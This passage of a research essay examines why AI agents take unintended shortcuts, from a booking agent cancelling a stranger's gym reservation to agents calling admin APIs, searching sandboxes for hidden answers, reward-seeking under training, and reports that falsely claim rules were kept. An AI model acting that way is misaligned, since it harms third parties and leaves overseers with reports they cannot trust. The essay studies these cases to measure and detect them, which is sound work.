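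The comparison after the repair is more informative. The drones' survival rate was 9 to 28 percentage points higher in trials with the leak than in trials with the name removed, and 18.5 points higher on average. For GLM-5.1, the rate was 94% with the name and 66% without it. However, Chen and colleagues calculate that the best possible designs reach only 78–85%, so knowing the scenario can't fully explain the 94%. The leak evidently helped, but exactly how much is uncertain.

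An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a harness that gave it a command line, went much further than reading a name. It downloaded a list of every endpoint in the game's API and called administrator endpoints that returned the hidden settings. In some sessions it also tried to reset the game after a failed final submission. Like the gym's server, this API accepted requests that its owners had never meant the caller to make. The paper describes this behaviour as frequent but doesn't give a rate. The behaviour often wasted the agent's steps and accounted for most of the model's unfinished runs.

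In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answers to 20 tasks and counted how often agents still looked for them. The tasks were past problems in three large open-source projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). Their solutions are public, so Gui blocked internet access and deleted all later versions of the code from the test machine. Eight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a comparison.

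Gui sorted the attempts into three levels of severity. In the mildest, the model searched the project's version history for the later fix. In the second, it searched the raw storage beneath that history for deleted versions. In the most serious, it left the project to search the rest of the disk or test the block on internet access. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model made an attempt, and more models tended to do so on harder tasks.

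The models differed widely. Ten of the 20 tasks came from FFmpeg and LLVM, and one of those ten normally involved looking through installed software. Of the other nine, MiniMax M3.1 Flash attempted a shortcut on eight and Kimi K2.7 on none. Opus 4.8 looked through installed software on the task where that was normal, but attempted no shortcuts on any of the 20.

Gui's results give no rate per run. A task counts if any of a model's three runs included an attempt, which makes attempts look more common than they are in a single run. If a model makes an attempt in a share *p* of its runs, the chance that a task counts is:

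```
1 − (1 − p)³
```

If *p* is one half, this is 87.5%. MiniMax's eight tasks out of nine are therefore about what we would expect from a model that looks for the answer in half of its runs. Gui cites other audits in which several open models made attempts in most runs.

Gui measured the inclination to look for a shortcut. No shortcut was available, so there is no exploit rate in the strict sense. The definition is broad. Even listing the system's library folders counts as most severe, though programmers do that for innocent reasons. Gui also chose the tasks because they were hard enough to provoke cheating. But a search can do harm even when it finds no answer. Gui notes that on a programmer's own computer, the same commands would reach personal files, other projects and login details. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task.

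### Security tests and the newest models

The 19 unsanctioned actions at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8%), according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

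The runs were not independent, so the usual margin of error would be too narrow for these figures. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. In other tests, rates are highest in this situation, though some agents here went beyond what was permitted even with correct instructions. AISI warns that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

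Newer models do better in the tests that their developers publish. OpenAI built one such test after its models broke into Hugging Face. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The 0% result is more reassuring the more runs it is based on. With 100 runs, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

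MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 runs of simulated security challenges, compared with 60 of 499 in an earlier configuration. The rate fell from 12% to 0.4% (95% Wilson interval 0.1% to 1.4%). OpenAI's 0% may come from different challenges, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Most errands do not involve attacking anything, so tests of ordinary office work and browsing are more relevant to a case like Bird's. In the model's system card, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, take excessive access or circumvent controls in such settings. The gym agent did the last of these. A comparison with an older model does not give the rate itself, since a fall from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1% would halve it.

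Progress from one model to the next isn't guaranteed either. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to do more than it was asked without asking for further directions. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) likewise describes an agent that did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

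OpenAI had a commercial reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes its account of the model's faults more credible. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that people expected a major improvement at handling tasks without human help. That ability makes an agent useful for errands. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test evidently didn't ensure that its successor would stay within bounds.

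If a company holds back models that perform badly, the rates it publishes for its released models will be lower than the rates across all the models it has trained. Holding them back is good for the public, but staff may still use an unreleased model internally, as Anthropic's employees did with early versions of Opus 4.6.

### What incident databases can count

Most public records of real cases are in databases that collect news reports. These databases can show that a kind of event has reportedly happened at least once, and they give the date, the product and a description of the harm.

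The number of entries in the AI Incident Database is a poor guide to the number of events, because the database groups similar cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first one reported. If 50 other people's OpenClaw agents cancelled strangers' gym bookings, the database could still have only one incident. Finding related cases is also difficult. The automatic list of incidents similar to the gym case includes a computer program's dismissal of an employee in 2014, Amazon's hiring tool and a dispute about defamatory search suggestions. To count unintended shortcuts, someone would have to read the entries and classify them.

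The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem, because it also includes *hazards*, events that could lead to harm. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers a product launch. The AI-generated labels can also mislead. The OECD labels the harm in the gym case "Economic/Property" and "Reputational", although the reported harm was a lost place on a waitlist. A rising number of entries could mean that agents misbehave more, that more people use them, or that journalists are more interested in them.

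Neither database records how many tasks agents completed without incident, so neither can be used to calculate a rate. Both also miss most incidents, because a case becomes public only if someone notices the shortcut, recognises that the service's owner did not intend it, and is willing to talk about it. A journalist or an editor then has to pick it up.

Most shortcuts probably go unnoticed. A user who asks for a gym class and gets it has no reason to check how the agent booked it, and the gym sees what looks like a normal booking from a member's account. Bird learned of the faults only because his agent told him, but agents' reports aren't dependable. In Chen and colleagues' drone game, agents in 39 sessions declared success for designs that had fallen well short of the target.

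Users who notice a shortcut may keep quiet, because the person best placed to report it has often benefited from it or is responsible for the agent. If, for illustration, users noticed one shortcut in five and published one in a hundred of those, each public case would represent 500 shortcuts. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they surely vary with the kind of shortcut, since a deleted database is much harder to overlook than an early booking.

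### Rates from real use

Developers can find far more cases than a news database contains, because they can search their own agents' transcripts. The largest published count comes from OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its employees use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company checked tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and no real conversation triggered the highest level.

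If "tens of millions" means 20 million, that is one alert in 20,000 runs, or 0.005%. This rate does not show that real use is safe, and it is not comparable with Thaman's 13.9%, because it counts all runs, including the many that presumably offered no shortcut. The alerts also cover several kinds of misbehaviour, and many came from staff who were deliberately trying to provoke it. Their number depends on OpenAI's alert threshold as well. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is a good sign but does not show how many cases both the employees and the monitor missed.

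OpenAI has also used AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour. The judges look for conversations in which the user becomes less happy, then consider whether something ChatGPT did was the cause. OpenAI found that such conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain misaligned behaviour. This ratio does not show how often misaligned behaviour occurs, and it applies to chat rather than to agents carrying out tasks. The method would also work badly for shortcuts that harm outsiders. If Lena's agent gets her into a class three weeks early, her mood will not drop, and the members who lose a fair chance at that place are not in the conversation.

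No developer is known to have published a base rate for consumer agents, meaning the share of ordinary errands in which the agent takes an unintended shortcut. The available figures leave an enormous range. For every 100,000 errands, the number with a shortcut would be:

| Share of errands that offer a shortcut | Agent takes 1% of them | Agent takes 10% | Agent takes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 90 |
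| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 | 900 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The exploit rates across the top are within the range found in tests of different models and tasks. The shares down the side are guesses, and they matter just as much. Missing ownership checks rank high in lists of common software faults, which suggests that opportunities are not rare, but a fault affects an agent only if the agent needs the faulty function.

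Measuring the overall share would not require a very large study. If the true share were 0.5%, a developer that reviewed 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts could expect to find about 50 shortcuts, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.4% and 0.7%. Reviewers would have to judge what each service's owner had intended, which is often unclear from a transcript, and users would have to let them read the transcripts.

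The companies that run the services could count some of these shortcuts themselves. If the gym's software provider records who sent each cancellation and who owned the booking, it can count the cancellations made by anyone other than the owner or staff. This count would include shortcuts that no user noticed, but the provider might not be able to tell whether a request came from an agent or a person.

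## Why pursuing a goal leads to shortcuts

The press usually explains such cancellations by saying that the agent is pursuing a goal. According to Axios, an agent with a goal may decide that hacking, deception or rule-breaking is "worth the payoff". An agent might book early because it picks whichever route is most likely to succeed, but it might also have misread its instructions or never seen the rule it broke. The evidence for some of these causes is much better than for others.

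### Limits that nobody stated

Suppose the class Lena wants is full. Her agent can put her on the waitlist, which gives her a 30% chance of a place, or use a flaw in the API, which gives her a 90% chance. In the simplest model of goal pursuit, the agent chooses the plan most likely to succeed among those that nobody has ruled out. Lena said nothing about flaws in APIs, so the agent uses the flaw, even if it has no hostile aim.

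A more careful agent allows for limits that nobody mentioned. Say it puts a probability of 0.2 on the studio forbidding the step, and treats a violation as *C* times as bad as the place is good. If the place is worth 1, the comparison is:

```
waiting:     0.3
shortcut:    0.9 − 0.2 × C

the agent waits if    0.9 − 0.2 × C < 0.3
that is, if           C > 3
```

So the agent abstains only if it weighs a violation at more than three times the value of the place. In general, the threshold is the gain in the chance of success divided by the probability that the step breaks a rule. Changing either number moves it a long way:

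| Situation | Honest route succeeds | Shortcut succeeds | Probability that the step breaks a rule | Agent abstains if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3 |
| The studio's rule is in the instructions | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 |
| No permitted route exists | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| The honest route works nearly as well | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| The agent has seen no sign of a rule | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 30 |

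These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that language models carry out this calculation, but it correctly predicts the direction of several measured effects. It predicts that stating the limit will greatly reduce shortcuts. This happened in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' sales setting, where the rate fell to nearly zero, and in the airline test once Anthropic had explained the purpose of the rule. The calculation also predicts that shortcuts will be common when the rules leave no other way to do the task, as in Aikido's gym app, and rare when honest work usually succeeds, as on Thaman's standard tasks.

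This model explains behavior on programming tasks less well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told AI models not to write code around the one faulty test, but this made only a small difference. Some of the AI models may have misunderstood the task. They had three attempts at each problem and saw the faulty test's expected output after each one, so they could reasonably have concluded that their job was to pass the tests. But Claude Opus 4.6 called an exposed API after Anthropic's testers had told it to use only the graphical interface, which unstated limits can't explain. In the model's terms, the probability of a violation was 1, but the agent's *C* was still too low to prevent it.

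There is also a third option, which is to ask. If Lena knows the studio's rules, her agent can use the flaw when she confirms that it's allowed (probability 0.8) and wait when she doesn't:

```
asking first:    0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
```

If asking has no downside, it is better than taking the shortcut without asking whenever *C* is above 0.6. An agent with a *C* of 2, for example, would take the shortcut if its only alternative was to wait, but would do better to ask. If the delay and annoyance of a question are as bad as losing a tenth of the value of the place, the threshold rises to 1.1. An agent that takes the shortcut without asking therefore either cares very little about violations, puts a high penalty on asking, or does not consider asking.

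### Training on outcomes

A model's training largely determines how much weight it gives to violations. Exploit rates tend to be higher after reinforcement learning, in which a *grader*, usually an automated program, scores the model's attempts.

Suppose that a model can attempt a task honestly, which succeeds 20% of the time, or by a shortcut that the grader doesn't notice, which succeeds 80% of the time. At first, the model tries the shortcut in 5% of its attempts. A success scores 1 and a failure 0. Many training methods compare each score with the average of all attempts, and strengthen or weaken the behaviour according to the difference, its *advantage*:

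```
average reward                 = 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23

advantage of the shortcut      = 0.80 − 0.23 = +0.57
advantage of the honest route  = 0.20 − 0.23 = −0.03
```

The training makes the shortcut more common. It also makes the honest route slightly less common, but only because four out of five honest attempts fail. Successful attempts get the same advantage (+0.77) by either route, so the training has no bias towards cheating.

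The shortcut's advantage shrinks as it spreads, because the average rises with it. When half the attempts use the shortcut, the average reward is 0.5 and the two advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. In a simple version of this process, the odds of the shortcut grow at a steady percentage rate. If its starting share is *x* and the speed of learning is *k*, the time it needs to reach half of all attempts is:

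```
time to reach 50% = ln((1 − x) / x) / (0.6 × k)

starting from 5%:      4.9 / k
starting from 0.1%:   11.5 / k
```

A shortcut that starts out fifty times rarer needs only 2.3 times as long to take over. Starting out rare is therefore weak protection if the training run is long, although a shortcut that the model never tries earns no reward and can't spread.

Two things could stop the shortcut from spreading. The model might get better at the honest route, and the shortcut would have no advantage if honest attempts succeeded 80% of the time. Or the grader might catch the shortcut and score it as a failure, but it would have to do this more than three times out of four before the honest route became more successful.

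Real training runs seem to follow roughly this pattern. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of one language model's training, borrows the idea from population genetics. It reports that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the scoring rules together predicted its spread better than other measures did. A related equation, with its one constant fitted on a single run, predicted score gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The report also found that changing the scoring rules predictably suppressed misbehaviour. Chance still matters, particularly early in training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a high-scoring action that the model happens to try early steers what it learns later.

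### Models that side with their grader

Nobody scores Lena's agent while it books a class, so reinforcement learning matters here only if its effects outlast the training. The lasting effect could be a habit, where the model repeats a trick that used to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its study with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, without thinking about how anyone will score it. The effect could also be *reward-seeking*, a more general tendency in which the model forms a view of what its grader rewards and acts on that view. A reward-seeking model may behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

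Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader act alike as long as the users and the grader want the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that its grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. The styles were equally correct ways of writing the same code, such as using single or double quotation marks.

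The measure is the difference between the two copies' behaviour. Suppose one copy uses single quotation marks in 70% of its programs when its documents describe them as the grader's preference, and the other uses them in 20% when they are described as the users' preference. The model then leans towards the grader by 50 percentage points. The documents described each party's preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the copies had no example to imitate. It also mattered that the documents gave the grader and the users opposing preferences, because in early trials with documents about only one party, models tended to assume that the other parties shared its preferences.

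Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions favoured the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed much less over the run. This is good evidence that training made the model pay more attention to its grader, not to authorities in general.

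They then tested honesty instead of quotation mark style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
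| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. The documents about finishing the task therefore changed its behavior little, and nearly all of the effect came from the documents about honesty. The late version may already have acted as though it would be graded only on results. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator.

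The promise resembles the gym case because in both, a known limit stands between the agent and a finished task. But there are good reasons not to apply the 87% to agents that run errands. The o3 versions had no safety training, unlike any model the public uses, and the company has since replaced o3 several times. The tendency to favour the grader also increased less clearly on the programming exercises in which the model worked as an agent than on short problems. The effect may not occur in all models, either. A course project, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, an Olmo 3 model also showed the smallest rise in specification gaming after this kind of training, so Olmo 3 models may be less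 affected than others.

### Why a general habit can spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, and tests it against actual training runs. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many kinds of task.

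An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how variety in training tasks could favor reward-seeking. In the model, each attempt either relies on a skill specific to the task or starts by working out what the grader wants, which is the reward-seeking approach. Practicing a specific skill helps mainly with that task and its close relatives, while practicing reward-seeking may help with every task, so each new kind of task reinforces it further. With enough variety, reward-seeking can become more common than the task-specific skills even if it starts out very rare.

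This depends on two assumptions: that thinking about the grader brings higher scores on average, and that the approach carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay calls some of its own assumptions unrealistic, and its only tests of them are simulations. It also notes that reward-seeking need not appear at all, because a model could in principle memorise a good action for every training task.

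For an agent booking gym classes, the more relevant trait is probably persistence. An agent that tries another way whenever the first one fails will score well on a huge range of tasks without needing to think about a grader. *Physics of RL* notes that its argument applies equally to other patterns of reasoning that lead to reward across enough of the training. Users usually want persistence too. But an agent that has learned to get past refusals will hardly distinguish a refusal from a web page from a refusal by the gym, unless its training also rewarded it for doing so.

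Current models' habits don't yet amount to a single consistent drive. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists common examples, such as writing test answers directly into code or playing down problems, and calls the pattern "somewhat incoherent". That fits test results, in which the same model can be scrupulous in one setting and cheat in another.

### Testing a flaw by using it

Bird's agent described its cancellation as a test. An agent that suspects a missing ownership check can't read the server's code, so the only way it can find out is to send a request and look at the reply. Take the two versions of Lena's studio, one with the check and one without, and consider what her agent could learn from each request it might send:

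| Request from Lena's account | Server without the check | Server with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel her own booking | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Cancel a booking that doesn't exist | Not found | Not found |
| Cancel a stranger's booking | Cancelled | Refused |

An agent can distinguish the two servers only by sending the last request, and if the flaw exists, that request removes the stranger's booking. With one account, the agent can't confirm the flaw without doing harm. A second account would solve this, but an agent running an errand normally has only its user's login.

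By contrast, the agent can test the booking limit by trying to book a place three weeks ahead and cancelling if the server accepts the date. Another member might miss out on the place in the meantime, but the test usually has no lasting effect. An agent that has learned to try things and look at the result may not distinguish between tests that it can and can't undo.

Training may make agents more likely to test what an action does by taking it. Developers usually train agents in disposable copies of software, which they reset after each attempt. A cancellation there harms nobody, and it yields information that may help the agent score higher. If the damage doesn't lower the score, training reinforces the habit. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it beyond the gym agent's own description of the cancellation.

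An experiment could help show why agents cancel strangers' bookings in a faulty booking app. Researchers could add a "dry run" option that reports what a cancellation would do without carrying it out. Agents that switched to the dry run and stopped there had mainly been looking for information, while those that confirmed the flaw in the dry run and then cancelled the booking for real were trying to get the stranger's place.

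### Rules the agent never sees

An agent that calls the API may never see a rule that appears only on the web page, and would then have little reason to suspect a limit. In the choice model, an agent that puts the probability of a violation at 0.02 abstains only if it weighs a violation at more than 30 times the value of the place, so even a scrupulous agent might go ahead.

The server's reply can strengthen the mistake, because "confirmed" is the only response the agent gets from the studio. People also tend to assume that a booking site won't sell them something it doesn't allow. That assumption is reasonable on a page that greys out forbidden dates, but much less so with an internal API that nobody designed for outsiders.

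Missing context probably explains some early bookings, but it is hard to say how many. Aikido's agent got past the limit nine times in ten, but the published figures don't separate runs in which it first saw the limit on the page from runs in which it went straight to the API. Missing context can't explain the worst part of Bird's story, the agent's treatment of a stranger's reservation, because an agent doesn't need to read a gym's rules to know that the reservation belongs to someone else.

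Telling the agent the rule would address this cause and also test for it. If researchers added "members may book up to seven days ahead" to the API's description of the booking function, an agent that had broken the rule because it didn't know it should stop. If the agent continued, it would be doing so for some other reason.

### Mistaken beliefs about the situation

An agent may know a rule but believe it doesn't apply because it thinks it is in a test or working on a copy. Several models in the security tests mistook real companies for simulated ones, and the PocketOS agent believed it was deleting test data.

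An agent that believes it may be in a simulation expects less harm from breaking a rule. Suppose Lena's agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the studio is simulated. If it is, breaking the studio's rules would hurt nobody, but the task would still count. The threshold for abstaining then doubles, from 3 to 6. At 90% it rises to 30, the same as for an agent that has hardly any reason to suspect a rule. An agent that cares a lot about other people can still harm them if it is confident enough that they don't exist.

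Some false beliefs seem to come from training. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, took the correct date on a clock as a sign that it was in a simulation. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced a similar confusion about dates in Google's Gemini largely to the teacher, an earlier model whose answers Gemini had learned to copy. Replacing the teacher's answers to a small set of prompts with another model's answers removed the confusion, but leaving those prompts out did not. Nobody has shown that Claude's suspicion of the date has a similar origin, but if it does, its developer could not easily remove it by deleting the obvious examples.

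An agent can also behave better because it believes nothing is real. In Højmark and colleagues' work, some models recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user because they expected evaluators to reward that. So how an agent behaves in a test may depend on what it thinks the test is for. Højmark and colleagues add that any model can be wrong about whether someone is grading it, and that continued training usually reduces such errors.

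False beliefs are only part of the explanation, though, because what a model already intends to do can influence what it believes. Mythos 5 kept attacking in Anthropic's reruns despite the added clues, so its belief that it was in a simulation looks at least partly like an excuse.

### The user's interests against everyone else's

An agent usually receives messages only from its user. If the published account is right, the person at the front of Bird's waitlist appeared in the agent's text only as a list entry and could not object.

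Suppose, for illustration, that the first person on a class waitlist has a 90% chance of getting in, the third has 50% and the agent's user, who is fourth, has 30%. If the agent cancels the first person's place, its user moves up to third and gains 20 percentage points, while the first person loses 90. Ignoring the two people in between, who also move up, the agent would consider this worthwhile only if it gave the first person's chances less than about 22% of the weight it gave its user's.

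That preference is strong, but the lower rate of cancellations in Aikido's test may be a sign that agents don't ignore other people completely. The preference also isn't always loyalty to an employer, since Claude Opus 4.5 got around its own airline's rules for a grieving customer. Sympathy for whoever is in the conversation explains that better, and would also favour Bird over a name on a waitlist.

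Researchers could test this by varying who is harmed. The first person on the waitlist would be a stranger in one version of the gym app and the user's partner, whose name appears in the user's calendar, in another. An agent that cancels the stranger's booking more often than the partner's is favouring its user's side. If it cancels both equally often, carelessness is the better explanation, because the agent probably hasn't considered whose booking it is.

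### Rival explanations

Most of these causes fit the goal-pursuit account, in which the agent has an aim, compares ways of reaching it and gives too little weight to everything else. At least three other accounts could explain the same events, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives a reason to take them seriously. It argues that training determines a model's motives even less than it determines its actions, so two models that have learned to act alike may do so for different reasons.

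Bird's agent may instead have been imitating human security testers. Language models learn from text that includes many reports in which a researcher notices an unprotected function, tries it, explains the fault and suggests a repair. The agent did nearly all of this. Engels and Nanda's work gives the idea some indirect support, since it shows that a model can pick up quite specific behaviour from the answers it learns to copy, including a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. But those answers came from another model, not from human security reports.

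The imitation account doesn't explain the details well. A good tester would not have used a stranger's booking, and the agent wrote its report only because Bird told it to. Imitation also can't explain the airline loopholes, which had nothing to do with security. It may have had more influence on how Bird's agent did the task and described its actions than on what the agent was trying to achieve.

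Agents may also take shortcuts because they judge norms poorly. In that case, the agent fails to see that it is breaking a rule, like a newcomer who takes a reserved seat, and isn't putting its goal above the rules. This is plausible for early bookings, where the harm is slight and the rule is arbitrary. It is much less plausible where a model identified the problem first, as Opus 4.6 did with the GitHub token and Mythos 5 did before it released its code. Still, a model that can state a norm may fail to apply it at the right moment, as people often do.

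The last alternative explanation is an ambiguous request, one of the conditions on ASD's list. This explains little about the first half of Bird's story. Aikido's agent got past the limit in half of its conversations after an ordinary request for a class, and "book me a class" is not usually ambiguous. Wording clearly matters, though, as the sales setting showed, and it may well have mattered for Bird's question about the waitlist.

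The accounts can all be partly right, even about a single case. Goal pursuit seems to best explain the booking limit case, though the agent's ignorance of some rules may have contributed. The cancellation is harder to explain. The ambiguous question, the agent's tendency to test and the weak claims of a stranger may all have contributed, but one message from the agent is too little evidence to tell how much each mattered.

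### Observations that would tell them apart

The accounts make different predictions if someone changes the gym test in the right way:

| Change to the test | Goal pursuit | Imitation of security testers | Poor judgement about norms | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user already has a place and gains nothing from the flaw | No cancellation | The agent still tests the flaw | No clear prediction | No cancellation |
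| The shortcut is a loophole in a written policy, not a security flaw | The agent takes it | The agent leaves it alone | The agent takes it | Depends on the wording |
| Researchers first ask the agent whether the step is acceptable | It answers no, then takes the step | It answers yes, as a test | It answers yes | It answers no, unless the user clearly asked for it |
| The user adds "only if the gym allows it" | Fewer shortcuts, but some remain when no permitted route exists | Little change | Little change | Almost no shortcuts |

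The airline loopholes are evidence against imitation as a general explanation. So is the timing in ABC's account, where Bird's agent did not report the cancellation flaw until it could help him. Two other findings support goal pursuit as an explanation. The models Thaman tested cheated more when honest work got harder, and Mythos 5 usually took a severely harmful action in the simulated test with no permitted solution. Imitation and a poor grasp of norms don't obviously explain why agents would respond to difficulty this way, although a harder task also gives any agent more time to stumble on a shortcut.

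The BrowseComp reruns are slight evidence against a strict version of goal pursuit, because Opus 4.6 could answer most of the questions without the leaked answers. The model may have taken such unnecessary shortcuts out of habit or because they were quicker, and either explains them more easily than calculation does.

Asking an agent directly, as in the third row, is easy but unreliable, because the agent may infer from the question that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues' method avoids this problem. Researchers could adapt it by training one copy of a model on documents in which gyms welcome early bookings made through their APIs, and another on documents in which gyms expel members for them. They would then give both copies the same faulty booking app and the same request. If only the first copy booked early, the original behaviour depended on what the model believed gyms would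 accept, and better information about norms should reduce it. If both copies booked early at the same rate, the model was disregarding the gym's wishes, whatever it believed them to be.

An experiment like that requires retraining the model. Outside researchers can do this with open models such as Olmo 3, but Anthropic would probably have to do it for Opus 4.6, the model that both Bird's and Aikido's agents used.

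## How shortcuts are detected

Bird learned what his agent had done because the agent told him. People find other shortcuts in a service's records, in the agent's transcript, or in tests that researchers build to detect them.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Whatever the agent mentions | Steps it leaves out or describes as routine | The user |
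| The service's logs, and complaints | Each request and its effect on the records | Breaches nobody searches for; the agent's instructions and reasons | The service's owner |
| Review of transcripts | Every step in order, often with a stated reason | What the service's owner intended; rare cases among many clean runs | The developer, or a user who has the transcript |
| A test run again after someone closes the shortcut | Whether the result depended on the shortcut | Shortcuts nobody knows about | Researchers and developers |

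### What the agent tells its user

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open models office work in fictional organisations. An agent could complete each task only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that lacked a second signature. An AI judge then sorted the final reports from 178 runs in which the agent had broken the rule. Added up across the models, the counts are:

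| What the report did | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed that the agent had kept the rule | 60 | 34% |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 | 28% |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 | 24% |
| Disclosed the violation | 24 | 13% |
| Left the violation out | 2 | 1% |

These shares don't describe agents in general, because the sample took up to ten cases per model for each of two ways of stating the rule, all from tasks where the agent broke the rule only when the harness urged it to finish. The models that users most need to check were also less likely to report breaking the rule. The six that broke rules most often each disclosed it in one to nine of their 19 or 20 reports, while each of the other six disclosed it in most of theirs.

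The second row covers reports like that of the agent that used an exceptional payment route to get around the missing signature. The agent wrote that it had "proceeded with the on-account disbursement method as per the documentation". The documentation reserved that method for payments a bank had returned, but a user who didn't know this would think the payment was routine. A report can also mislead by leaving something out. In an example from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a model reviewed a program's security and described at length what it had covered, but never mentioned that it had not opened 25 of the 100 files.

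Other tests found agents to be more honest. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of 14 agent set-ups never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut. Each had only 12 chances to do so, however, so a set-up with no such reports could still have a true rate as high as 26%. The test also measured shortcuts and misleading reports together, so an agent that seldom takes shortcuts scores well however it reports them, whereas Lee and colleagues looked only at reports that followed a violation. In the pilot for *Truthgate* (2026), a small model hid no failures in 36 attempts at impossible programming tasks, which puts its true rate of hiding failures below about 8% on those simple tasks.

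Agents' reports from real use are often unreliable for more ordinary reasons. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the record of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Most of the claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them had overstated success. Most of these false or unsupported claims may not have involved a shortcut, but they make an agent's report of success weak evidence that it did the job as intended.

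Asking the agent directly may help reveal shortcuts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, wrote thousands of questions about what had happened during 37 programming tasks. A model that read only the agents' reports answered 52% correctly, one that read the full record answered 93%, and the agents themselves, asked on the spot, answered 94%. A user who asks "Did you work around any limits?" may therefore learn something the report left out. However, a user who suspects nothing won't ask, and an agent may be less truthful about breaking a rule than about the ordinary facts that most of the study's questions covered, such as failed attempts and remaining risks.

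### Why the service sees nothing wrong

Suppose Lena's agent has booked her class three weeks ahead through the faulty API, and another member, Omar, has booked through the page. The studio's log might read:

```
member   request         class       days ahead   result
Omar     createBooking   Tue 7:00         3       confirmed
Lena     createBooking   Thu 7:00        21       confirmed
```

Both requests came from real customers with valid logins, and the server accepted both, so software that watches for failed logins or refused requests would not flag either one. To find Lena's booking, someone would have to search for bookings made more than seven days ahead, and few people would do that unless they already doubted that the server enforced the limit.

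Lee and colleagues could rely on server records because they had decided in advance which payment or file the agent must not change, and a program then checked whether it had. They state the principle as "A tool accepting a command does not make the command permitted." The operators of a real service have to work out which accepted requests broke a rule.

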